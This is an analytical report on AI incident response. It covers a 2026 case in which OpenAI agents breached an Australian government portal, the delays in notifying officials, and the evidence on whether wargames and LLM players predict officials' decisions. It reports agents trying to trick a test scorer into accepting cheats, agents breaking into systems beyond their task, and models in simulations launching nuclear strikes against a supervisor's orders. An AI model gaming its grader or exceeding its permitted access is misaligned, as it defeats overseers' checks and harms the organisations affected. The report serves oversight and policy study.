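Those dates suit a study of how the agents cooperated. They leave out the warnings of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July and the response that began on 19 July, which an emergency planner would most want checked independently. The public has mainly OpenAI's word for what happened in those periods. The company did publish facts that embarrass it, which is some reason to believe the rest. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

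The agents' motives were much easier to discover than Robot Insurgency's players expected. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents shared the message board and spent days trying to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheats. The Australian agent was looking for figures on medical spending. Investigators could learn these motives because the developer knew what task it had set and had kept records of what the agents did. If someone had stolen the model and run it elsewhere, investigators could not have looked up the motive, even if it was just as mundane.

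### Telling the right people

There were three delays, each with a different remedy. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the breach, then waited at least 29 days before it e-mailed anyone in Australia, a total of 84 days. The news took another nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute.

If Australia had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, the e-mail would have arrived around 15 August, saving 26 of the 93 days. The rule wouldn't have helped OpenAI find the breach or sped up the e-mail's passage through the government.

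Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had learned to inform people "even with partial information". Telling people early is the better policy when the victim may still be exposed. Services Australia could have closed the portal a month earlier without knowing why the agent had broken in. The company might then have to correct itself in public, but that is a small drawback.

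The e-mail reached Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, and the agency's cybersecurity staff saw it at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, during a daily sweep of the inbox. They began checking the claim on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. OpenAI and the Australian government already had contacts at a much higher level. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the e-mail, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news story. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach about three weeks before that meeting.

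The Australian case supports CISA's view that exercises are useful for learning whom to call. But any contacts OpenAI made in CISA's exercise were in Washington, and they don't help much with a breach in Canberra. Sending one message to a real inbox during an exercise would probably have exposed the weakness in an afternoon, but the test would have to be repeated in many countries. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and is spending over $500,000 a day on computing to search old records for more. Rehearsals usually involve one crisis with a few obvious people to call, whereas a developer in OpenAI's position needs to find the right contact at a hundred organisations.

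### Who led, and who spoke

RAND's games begin with the cabinet meeting and giving instructions. In Australia, an agency's security team worked on the problem for days before the Prime Minister heard about it. That was sensible for an unconfirmed weakness in an old statistics website, but it meant that the cabinet's decisions depended on a junior official recognising that the message mattered. Exercises that begin with ministers already in the room leave out this step.

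Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that once ministers knew, the government set up a taskforce, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, helped with a forensic investigation. The portal was closed and its data moved to more secure systems. The Australian Federal Police had the power to investigate but had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. RAND's players rarely mention this kind of gap.

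The companies led the response to the Hugging Face incident throughout. OpenAI's account of its response names its own teams, outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood and the affected firms, but no government agency. This doesn't show whether either company contacted one, or whether anyone used CISA's playbook. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It is now adding a procedure for misbehaving models, including who may pause or end an activity, so the old plan apparently left this unclear. An exercise on the old plan might have found this gap before a real incident.

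Public panic was less of a problem than RAND's players had feared. The tabled messages show Australian staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September, he had to explain an incident that was three months old. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", while Marles assured the public that the impact was relatively minor. Both statements were fair, but they are hard to fit into one headline. Exercises could rehearse this kind of announcement by giving the company and the government separate press officers and letting either publish first.

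Governments did little together in these cases. The exercises' hardest diplomatic question, whether to confront China or work with it, didn't arise in Australia because OpenAI identified itself. Albanese raised the matter with Altman by phone. On 21 September, three days before the announcement, Australia joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call to control frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026). That call concerned future rules and didn't test whether two governments could contain an agent running in both countries.

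### The reviews since October

A parliamentary committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October with early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wants independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Such experts could have shortened OpenAI's 29-day wait if the company's security team had told them.

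On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by the Prime Minister's department and five other bodies. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says that Australia will oblige companies to report immediately when their models go rogue, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no duty and sets no start date. The review's wording supports EconoTimes, since the third recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". However, Albanese said that national standards due by the end of the year would require proper notification.

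The government published the recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a page on a site that tracks AI incidents. Without the findings, nobody outside the government can tell whether the inbox was understaffed or the rules for escalating a message were bad, or judge whether the corrections fit what went wrong. The tabled messages, which a senator had to request, are more useful for this than the official review.

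### Why small incidents leave emergency powers untested

No government had to order a shutdown in either case, because the models ran on OpenAI's own computers and the company wanted to stop them. Governments need emergency powers when the owner of the machines refuses to act, can't act, or doesn't believe there is an emergency. A small incident with a cooperative developer ends before governments need those powers, so it tests detection, tracing and notification but gives almost no evidence of whether section 706 or a Commerce Department letter would work against an escaped agent.

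More incidents of the same kind wouldn't help much. Even if none of the 100 or so cases that OpenAI has reported to other organisations needed a government order, up to 3% of such incidents might still need one, by the calculation used earlier for repeated exercises. That upper limit is too low, because the cases all involve one company and could easily share the same few causes.

OpenAI's shutdown of its own models is more informative. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible for most of the attack, but on 29 July they found one more version running and shut that down too. OpenAI controlled every machine and had strong reason to hurry, yet it took nine days from discovering its agents' role to find the last version. This is the best real evidence for the RAND players' doubts about a government shutdown, because a government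 would be looking for copies on other people's computers.

Nobody had to weigh lives against disruption either. Closing a statistics portal inconveniences researchers, but closing a cloud region could stop a hospital from treating patients. An exercise could start from the July facts and change only the company's attitude. In this version, Hugging Face would ask the government for help on the second day of the attack, and the developer's lawyers would reply that the alerts are a normal result of testing and that stopping would ruin months of research. The players would have to choose a legal power, find someone to sign the order, and decide how much evidence they need before acting.

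## Do players in an exercise behave as officials do in a real crisis?

No government in 2026 had to decide whether to shut down an AI system on someone else's computers, so nobody can compare RAND's players with officials who faced the same choice. The evidence on whether players behave like officials comes from other conflicts, including pay disputes, Cold War crises and the Vietnam War.

How realistic an exercise needs to be depends on what its organisers claim for it. If they claim that it predicts officials' decisions, for example that a cabinet would order a cloud company to disconnect a whole region, the prediction is useful only if officials would choose as the players did. They might claim only that it shows which considerations will matter to officials, such as doubt about who is responsible. Or they might claim that the players thought of a possibility nobody had listed, as one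 group in Robot Insurgency did when it noticed that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks. That remark would be just as useful if a student had made it, because an engineer can check it.

These claims are all compatible with Rubel's (2022) definition of valid knowledge from a wargame, which is knowledge that corresponds to the real world closely enough to help solve a problem. By that definition, the same session can produce good ideas but bad forecasts.

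### Parson's cautious view

Edward Parson, who works mainly on environmental policy and negotiation, considered four uses of games in a book chapter, *What Can You Learn from a Game?* (Parson, 1996), and was enthusiastic about two of them.

He thought games unsuitable for most experiments because organisers can't easily repeat a complex game under controlled conditions. He also doubted that games could teach decision-makers the essentials of a complicated problem. To do so, a game must contain insights that are "true, important, relatively enduring", and the players must not already understand something more important that the designers missed. A minister who plays Robot Insurgency is told that rogue agents can spread around the world in a week, but that is an assumption in the script. She may know much better than the designers how long her department takes to answer a letter, which could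 affect the outcome just as much.

Parson thought most of the value of games so far lay in prompting creativity and new insights. For this, players need the standing to criticise the scenario and a sober debriefing in which to test the game's lessons against their own experience. Organisers could partly meet these conditions by spending ten minutes asking players which parts of the story couldn't happen.

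He also thought games could combine technical knowledge with political and economic knowledge, though few had tried. AI emergencies seem well suited to such games. An engineer might know whether anyone can find all the copies of a model, a lawyer might know who has the authority to order a shutdown, and a hospital manager might know how long the backup generators last, but none of them could plan the response alone.

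His doubts about experiments have held up less well, because researchers have since repeated some simple games often enough to compare groups. One researcher has also compared role-players' decisions with what happened in real conflicts.

### Role-players against experts

In 1999 the New Zealand government split its remaining electricity generator into three companies. Contact Energy, a private competitor, wanted to know how the new companies would behave, so its executives played their managers in a series of trading simulations. The executives ignored the results because they differed so much from how they thought the market should work. A Contact manager later said that the exercise had "already foretold the future", and the company suffered for ignoring it. This case alone is weak evidence, since companies have less reason to talk about role-plays that turned out wrong.

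In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) ran a test using six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. For each conflict, everyone received the same description and the same list of three to six possible decisions.

- In the unaided group, 290 people read the description and picked the decision they thought most likely, which produced 207 forecasts.
- Twenty-one game theorists, out of 558 whom Green approached, made 99 forecasts.
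- Another 933 people, mostly students, acted out the conflicts. Each read a role before reading about the situation, then met the other characters and negotiated until the group reached a decision or ran out of time. Each group's decision counted as one forecast, for a total of 158.

The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision. Most of the unaided and role-play results for four of the conflicts come from earlier work by Armstrong, a forecasting researcher.

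| Conflict | Random guess | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seeking government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| A manufacturer's proposal to a trading partner | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American footballers' share of revenue | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| A steel company's investment | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| A drug company and a disputed drug | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
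| Nurses' pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

The students who acted out the conflicts forecast much better than people who only thought about them, and were ahead in all six conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, role-play would come out ahead in all six by luck one time in 64. But six conflicts is a small sample, and the 158 forecasts don't make it larger, because the question is how the method would do on a new conflict.

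Role-play was still wrong more than a third of the time. Most groups chose the real decision in five of the six conflicts and the wrong one in the artists' protest, so a manager who ran ten groups and followed the majority would have done better than one who ran a single group.

Playing a part seems to work because it changes how people read the same facts. In an experiment Green describes, researchers gave everyone the same papers about a legal dispute and asked for a fair settlement. Those told to act as the complainant's lawyer gave a different answer from those told to act for the defendant. So someone playing the Commerce Secretary will probably read an intelligence report differently from someone playing the Attorney General, even if both are junior analysts.

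Game theorists could object that Green had picked the wrong conflicts. Herbert Gintis, an economist, told him that predicting individual real conflicts was "not what game theory is good at". So Green's *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004) added three conflicts of types that game theorists preferred. Across eight conflicts, five of them from the first study, game theorists got 31% right, students using their judgement 32% and role-players 62%. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, also tested structured analogies, in which experts use the outcomes of similar past conflicts as a guide. These forecasts were right 45% of the time. Neither the forecasters' expertise nor working together appeared to affect accuracy, although experts had expected otherwise.

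In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, Armstrong argues that the first study's design favoured the game theorists and that role-play's true advantage is probably larger. He isn't a neutral judge, since Green's work extended his own. A more serious worry is that researchers who know how a dispute ended might emphasise the details that turned out to matter when they describe it, and so unintentionally help the role-players. The footballers' dispute is the least open to this problem, because Armstrong took the description from articles published before the negotiations began. Role-players got 60% of those forecasts right, about the same as their average, so hindsight probably doesn't explain the whole result.

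The forecasters also chose from a short list of decisions that somebody else had written. Officials facing a rogue AI would have to come up with the options themselves. The parties in Green's conflicts were people with ordinary aims, such as higher pay, whereas nobody can read a role description and reliably act like an AI system with unknown goals.

RAND's games also differ from most of Green's role-plays in having only one side. The closest match is the drug company's case, where all the players sat on the company's board and nobody represented the consumers. They still got 76% right, so leaving out the other side may not be a great handicap when the aim is to learn what the board's side would do. But game theorists did even better on this case. Green suggests that the real board simply followed its own interests, which makes a decision easy to predict.

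### Who plays, and what they have to lose

Most of Green's successful forecasters were students, but research on nuclear wargames suggests that students may not be good stand-ins for officials. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used archival records to study why American officials in Cold War games decided against nuclear attacks. According to Ludvik (2019), who reviewed Pauly's work in *Article Review 120*, there were 26 games between 1958 and 1972. The officials were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s.

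These results are compatible. Green compared students acting out a conflict with experts thinking about it, and had very few experienced role-players. In one session of the nurses' dispute, he used ten people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators and professional mediators. Neither of their two groups had reached an agreement after an hour and a half, while most of the other groups took between 45 minutes and an hour. The two experienced groups then named the real decision as the most likely outcome. Experienced people may therefore behave differently, and perhaps more slowly, even if they reach the same outcome. A nuclear decision also depends on knowledge that students lack, such as what the weapons would do and how an enemy might retaliate.

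Pauly's records are better evidence of what officials consider in a crisis than of what they would decide. Leaders haven't used nuclear weapons since 1945, so always predicting restraint would have been right without any games. Players cited deterrence, meaning fear of retaliation, in 12 games, the weapons' lack of practical use in nine and their country's reputation in eight. Only three records contain ethical arguments. Ludvik thinks about a quarter of these classifications are debatable, and players might prefer to give practical reasons in front of colleagues even if they had moral ones. But the records show which arguments officials were willing to make to one another, which also matters in a real cabinet.

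One of the 26 games, DETEX, helps show how far a script controls the players. Its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as possible, but the players still couldn't see how using them would deter further attacks. A result is much more persuasive when players resist such a script than when they follow it.

A few months before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Pentagon official John McNaughton took part in games designed by the economist Thomas Schelling. During the crisis he remarked that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Few people have been able to make that comparison, so his opinion deserves some weight. But he was comparing how the two felt, and a game can feel realistic and still lead players to the wrong decision.

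For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a wargame as an experiment, which Parson thought was rarely possible. Their 580 players formed 115 teams, each playing the cabinet of a fictional country whose nuclear-armed neighbour had seized a region and later launched an invasion. The researchers randomly gave each team one of four versions. Some teams could disable the enemy's nuclear command system with a cyberattack, some had the same weakness in their own system, some had both the cyberattack and the weakness, and some had neither.

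No team used nuclear weapons at the start of the crisis. After the invasion, 9% of all teams did. The rate was 21% among teams that had only the cyber weapon, 11% among teams that had both the weapon and the weakness, and zero among the rest. If nine teams used nuclear weapons and the cyber weapon made no difference, there would be a one in 512 chance that all nine came from the half that had it.

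Random assignment makes this comparison fairly robust. If all the players were too calm because nobody could really die, that would affect the four groups about equally, and the difference between them could still be real. The 9% figure is much less reliable because it depends on who played and how frightened they were. Over half the players had at least 15 years' professional experience, but only 16% claimed nuclear expertise. An AI exercise could use the same design to test whether an official hotline to Beijing makes players less likely to recommend a confrontation, but it wouldn't reliably show how often a real cabinet would recommend one.

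The players also trusted their own weapon more than they feared the enemy's, although the researchers had described both in nearly identical language. After the invasion, just over 30% of the teams without the cyber weapon still wrote one into their plans. Players in every Robot Insurgency group similarly argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI, without knowing whether this would work. Optimism about one's own tools may well be common in real cabinets too, so planners have reason to watch for it.

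Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, propose wargames as a method for studying events that are rare or hard to observe. They suggest that players behave more like real decision-makers than survey respondents do, because the game is more immersive, players may be senior, they interact with each other and they face the consequences of their choices. Supporters now make the same argument for studying AI, and Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, applies it to the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. But being more realistic than a survey is a low standard if the aim is to predict a cabinet's decision. Players in RAND's AI games also don't face the consequences of their choices, because the agents spread regardless of what the players advise.

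Schneider and colleagues say that wargames are better at explaining outcomes than predicting them. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, finds this puzzling, since someone who knows why people act should be better at predicting what they will do next. She is right about tendencies, since the researchers can reasonably predict that a cabinet with a cyber weapon will be more aggressive than one without, but they can't predict what a particular cabinet will do in a given crisis. Tecott also calls it a leap to assume that players think as policymakers would if the destruction of cities and the deaths of millions were really at stake.

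### The Sigma games and the Vietnam War

The best-known example of a game whose results matched later events is Sigma, a series the Pentagon ran from 1962 to 1967 to explore a war in Southeast Asia. The players included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and Generals Curtis LeMay and Earle Wheeler, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. The question was whether the United States could defeat the communist forces by bombing while limiting both its own losses and the war.

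The first of the 1964 games took place from 6 to 9 April. The Hoover Institution's archive record, *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964), describes three teams of about 15 players each, who made two moves. The game used free adjudication, meaning umpires decided the results by judgement rather than fixed rules.

*1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, a newspaper article in the CIA's files, describes a game that year in which Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam. This was probably the April game, because Wheeler was still the Army's chief of staff. The American team bombed North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the rebels in the South. Wheeler's team responded by sending more troops south. Robert Johnson, a former State Department official, recalled that the game ended with the Americans still bombing and the situation in South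 Vietnam "worse than ever". The wider study that included the game also predicted growing opposition to the war in the United States.

The real war followed a similar course. In March 1965 the United States began a sustained bombing campaign and landed Marines at Da Nang. North Vietnam sent more troops. By 1968 there were more than 500,000 American troops in South Vietnam, protests had spread at home, and President Johnson had decided not to run again. The Americans left in 1973, and the North took Saigon two years later.

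The players behaved much as both governments later did. Wheeler's team responded to bombing as Hanoi would, and the American team kept bombing after the bombing had stopped helping, as Washington did for over three years. The players also declined to use nuclear weapons, which the United States never used in Vietnam. In Pauly's records of the April game, the only reason players gave was that the weapons would have no practical use.

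People might not be discussing these games if the Vietnam War had gone differently. Pauly's 26 games also include one about a crisis in Poland, which is not nearly as famous as a forecast. If each of the 26 independently had only a 5% chance of closely resembling a later event, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%. A historian who starts with the Vietnam War and looks for a game that fits it is therefore likely to find an impressive match, even if games have no predictive power.

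Some of the resemblance between the Sigma games and the Vietnam War was also easier to achieve than it looks. North Vietnam could give in, carry on as before or send more troops, so a random guess would have been right one time in three. Accounts differ on whether the 1963 or the 1964 game produced the forecast that America would send half a million troops. The Hoover Institution says the games accurately predicted the dates of the bombing campaign and the Da Nang landing. If those dates were part of the scenario, the designers chose them, so they are evidence about the Pentagon's planning rather than about how players behave.

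Luck still doesn't explain this well, because the game got the mechanism right as well as the result. The general playing Hanoi had a reason to send more troops, and Hanoi probably had much the same reason. But intelligence analysts had doubts about bombing that didn't depend on the game. One CIA officer criticised players at the April session for too readily assuming that attacks on the North would weaken it or make it call off the rebels. So the game may have added little to what the sceptics already believed, and its forecast could have reflected the umpires' opinions.

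Ford writes in *The US Decision To Go Big*, an official history of the CIA's part in the decision, that policymakers ignored game results that didn't support their enthusiasm for bombing. Some of them had played, including Bundy, who recommended sustained bombing in February 1965, and Wheeler, who had played Hanoi and, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, supported escalating the war. Wheeler knew how he had responded to American bombs in the game, but his job was now to win the war for the United States. This fits Green's experiments, which suggest that a person's role can matter more than what that person knows.

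In a fairer historical test, researchers would take every recorded game from a period, write down what each one implied before looking at later events, and count the matches. They would have to decide how to treat games about crises that never happened, which might be most of the games.

### What distorts players' behaviour

Players can order drastic measures without living with the results, which should make them bolder. Players of Intelligence Rising attacked their rivals in the closing minutes, when they had least to lose. Yet officials in the Cold War games were cautious even though the bombs were imaginary, probably because their colleagues were watching. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* compares two RAND games from the 1950s. Neither had real consequences, but only one group of players used nuclear weapons. The lack of consequences does distort how people play, but a serious setting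 can reduce the distortion.

The same distortion makes disruption look less harmful than it is. In a game, a player who disconnects a cloud region doesn't have to take a call from a hospital that relied on it. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide whether to stop a real test. Stopping it would have had consequences for them, and they let it run.

Exercises compress time, which makes governments look more decisive than they are. All 17 of Green's groups that played the steel company reached a decision within about an hour, and some complained that they needed longer. Real officials have to wait for lawyers, translators and people who are asleep. In Australia, one e-mail took nine days to get from an agency to the Prime Minister's office. A short exercise also leaves out the second night without sleep, when officials might make their worst decisions. Tabletop exercises will therefore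 underestimate delays, and they may overestimate how carefully people think several days into a crisis.

Deference is harder to predict, because it depends on who is in the room. If a real deputy secretary sits beside junior analysts, they may agree with her whatever their assigned roles, and the notes will record a consensus that is mostly her opinion. Players of equal rank can instead overrule their leader. One player in the cyber-nuclear game reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use nuclear weapons. Advisers can't do that to a real President on the night of a crisis. Groups of equals probably make more moderate decisions than a government with an impulsive leader would, and groups with one dominant senior official disagree less than independent advisers would.

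**Knowing that something will happen** makes players too alert. Suppose one severe security alert in 200 is a real breach, and an engineer sees evidence that is 20 times as likely in a breach as in a false alarm. The probability of a breach is still only about 9%, so the engineer may not stop the system. A player who is already 90% sure that the organisers have planned a breach will be more than 99% sure after seeing the same evidence, and will probably stop it. Exercises therefore make people seem quicker to recognise an emergency than they really are, unless the organisers hide the test among ordinary alerts.

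Organisers can also distort an exercise. Tecott warns that umpires work quickly and out of sight, and sometimes push a game in the direction they want without acknowledging it. They may want to frighten the players or reassure them.

### Which AI findings survive?

A finding from an exercise is more believable when the exercise's distortions favor the opposite result. The DETEX players turned down nuclear weapons in a game that encouraged their use, so their restraint is convincing. By the same reasoning, the AI exercises' reports of what players found difficult are better evidence than their reports of what players decided.

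| Finding from the AI exercises | Effect of the distortions | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Players would quickly isolate data centres and shut systems down | The absence of real costs and the expectation of an attack both make this more likely | Not much as a prediction |
| Players doubted that the government could carry out a shutdown | An imaginary shutdown is easy, so the distortions push against the finding | Most of it |
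| Players disagreed about confronting China while they didn't know who was responsible | The script hid the cause, but had no obvious effect on which side players took | The disagreement, but not how many would take each side |
| Players in Intelligence Rising attacked rivals as the game was ending | Low costs and a known ending both encourage attacks | Not much |
| Players often broke agreements to slow down | Cheating in a game costs little, and facilitators asked about it directly | That cheating is a danger, but not how common it would be |
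| Rogue agents might compromise telecommunications | None that matters | All of it, as something for engineers to check |

No published AI exercise supports a claim about how often a real government would choose a particular response. The exercises were run too few times, and most had too few players who had held the jobs they were playing. RAND's players were also advising a President who wasn't there, so their choices can at best predict the advice a President would hear, which he might reject.

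The evidence on the considerations players raise is better. Some of the RAND players' worries, such as slow attribution, came true in the incidents of 2026. This is encouraging, but the comparison also relies on hindsight, and it is easy to remember the worries that came true and forget the others.

Players can list possibilities that planners missed, but their list may still be incomplete. An organisation that planned only for what players imagined would probably not have been ready for a warning sent to a public tip-off inbox.

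## Can language models replace human players?

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times, too few to show how often officials would behave in a particular way. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could play the same scenario hundreds of times overnight, and much more cheaply. Hays and White (2024), in *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain*, write that a cyber exercise run by an outside firm usually costs $30,000 to $50,000 and that CISA's planning materials suggest at least three months of preparation.

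In the 1980s, RAND had software that could play wargames, but such programs needed fixed rules and a list of permitted moves. Players in a tabletop exercise can propose anything, and no program could make sense of their answers until language models arrived.

### How a model plays

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a free program from In-Q-Tel's IQT Labs. The program gives each model player the story so far and a persona, such as "lawyer" or "data scientist", and asks what it would do. If the players form a team, one of them merges the answers into a joint plan. A model acting as moderator then reads all the plans and writes an account of what happens over the next month, which becomes part of the story for the next round. The designers found that they could get the kind of unplanned events that occur in real crises by adding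 three words to the moderator's instructions: "Include unexpected consequences."

Hogan and Brennen used the program to play HAIWIRE, In-Q-Tel's role-play about AI incidents. A full game took less than a minute on an ordinary graphics card, while a small group of people needs twenty minutes or more. But a single model player stood in for the whole group, so nobody could disagree about who was in charge. Players' most useful complaints in the human exercises were about that kind of confusion, so a faster game that leaves it out loses much of its value.

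Other researchers give the model a menu of actions instead, because choices from a menu are easier to count and compare with people's.

### Models against national security experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough comparison of language models with experts. The study divided 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds into 48 teams. Each team advised the US President on a standoff near Taiwan between an American carrier group and a large number of Chinese militia boats. In the second move, a new AI-enabled weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Teams had 21 possible actions over the two moves. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played 80 simulated games each, with one model writing the whole team's discussion.

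GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means that the model and the experts chose an action at rates that weren't statistically significantly different, which is a loose standard with samples this small. If half of all teams choose an action, a gap of up to about 18 percentage points between 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones would still count as a match. GPT-4o, the newest model, matched the fewest actions, so there was no sign that more capable models were becoming more like the experts.

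All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose to use the AI weapon for automated targeting more often. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the President's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis.

The models did better on the questions the wargame was designed to answer. The experts' choices depended on whether China was trying to escalate, but not on the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training, and the same was true of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Models might therefore be better at predicting which details of a scenario affect people's choices than how often people would choose each action, though three details are too few to establish this.

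The simulated discussions were poor. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Telling them to argue did not help. Describing the whole team as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths also made no significant difference. This is a serious weakness, because human players' beliefs strongly affected their advice in games such as Two Moonshots.

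Hogan and Brennen did find an effect of personas. In a simulated dispute between two fictional countries, armed conflict broke out in one of 20 runs when both leaders were doves, in four when one was a hawk and in 14 when both were. But Hogan and Brennen had told the hawks to pursue the national goal "even if it requires starting a war", which almost dictates the result. A model may follow such an instruction without being able to work out how a particular sort of person would behave.

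### Newer models against students

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on four crisis simulations that students in US graduate courses had already played. Each student group represented a country or an organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The table shows how often each model picked the same action as the students.

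| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each menu had three to six actions, so a random guess would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time. By the second round, the models did about as well as random guessing.

Solopova and colleagues interpret the decline in agreement as models' choices diverging from people's as a crisis develops. But part of the decline occurs because the simulation with the highest agreement, about an American wildfire, had only one round, so its 18 decisions counted in the first round and not in the second. Gemini matched the students on 34 of 63 decisions in round 1 and 15 of 45 in round 2. If it had matched them on every wildfire decision, its first-round score on the other three simulations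 would have been 16 of 45, almost the same as in round 2.

Each role also seems to have had only one group of students. A second group might have disagreed with the first as often as the models did, in which case 33% wouldn't be a bad score.

### Do current models still escalate?

In 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put copies of one model in charge of eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation could send messages and choose up to three other actions a day from a list of 27, and a separate model described the consequences. All five models tested this way escalated, even when the story began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare except with a version of GPT-4 that lacked the usual safety training, where they made up 7% of actions in the neutral scenario. They made up about 0.2%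 of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario, and the standard GPT-4 never launched one.

Those results depend partly on the scoring, which adds four points for a show of strength and subtracts two for a conciliatory act. A nation that did one of each would therefore count as escalating. No people played the game, so the results don't show whether the models were more aggressive than officials would have been.

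Later studies have found escalation too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models with similar results, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders. The most dramatic findings come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time, and each announced an intention that could differ from its action.

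At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a token one to complete surrender, but never chose any of them. In 1962, by contrast, Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it always used tactical nuclear weapons and won 75% of the time. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the particular scenarios they came with.

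The rules probably explain some of this aggression. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough gain won the game, whereas real leaders also want to protect their cities.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by CSIS and the data company Scale AI, found far less nuclear use. The researchers varied the details of 151 scenarios to make 9,514 prompts and gave each prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, though they chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

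GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the difference can't come only from the models. Payne's games were also longer, with about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one. Length therefore explains some of the gap, but not the full 95% rate. The rest presumably comes from the rules, the deadlines and an opponent who retaliates.

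Small changes to a prompt can also change what models recommend. On average, the models in Jensen and colleagues' study chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine, but the effect of language is harder to justify. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the last decision in an invented conflict and changed only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English. In the Greenland game in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), all eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, while emphasising norms strongly reduced escalation.

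The 2024 finding therefore holds in a weaker form. Current models often escalate in games between rival states, but the rate varies too much with the set-up for any single figure to represent "AI" in general. The finding that models and people choose differently also seems to hold, though Solopova and colleagues used students and had a much smaller sample than Lamparth and colleagues.

### Why a thousand runs aren't a thousand players

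Suppose a model plays an AI emergency 1,000 times and orders a data centre to shut down in 700 of those runs. The usual margin of error, about three percentage points, applies only to how often this model orders a shutdown when given this prompt. If real cabinets would order the shutdown 40% of the time, the model's estimate is 30 points too high, and more runs wouldn't correct it.

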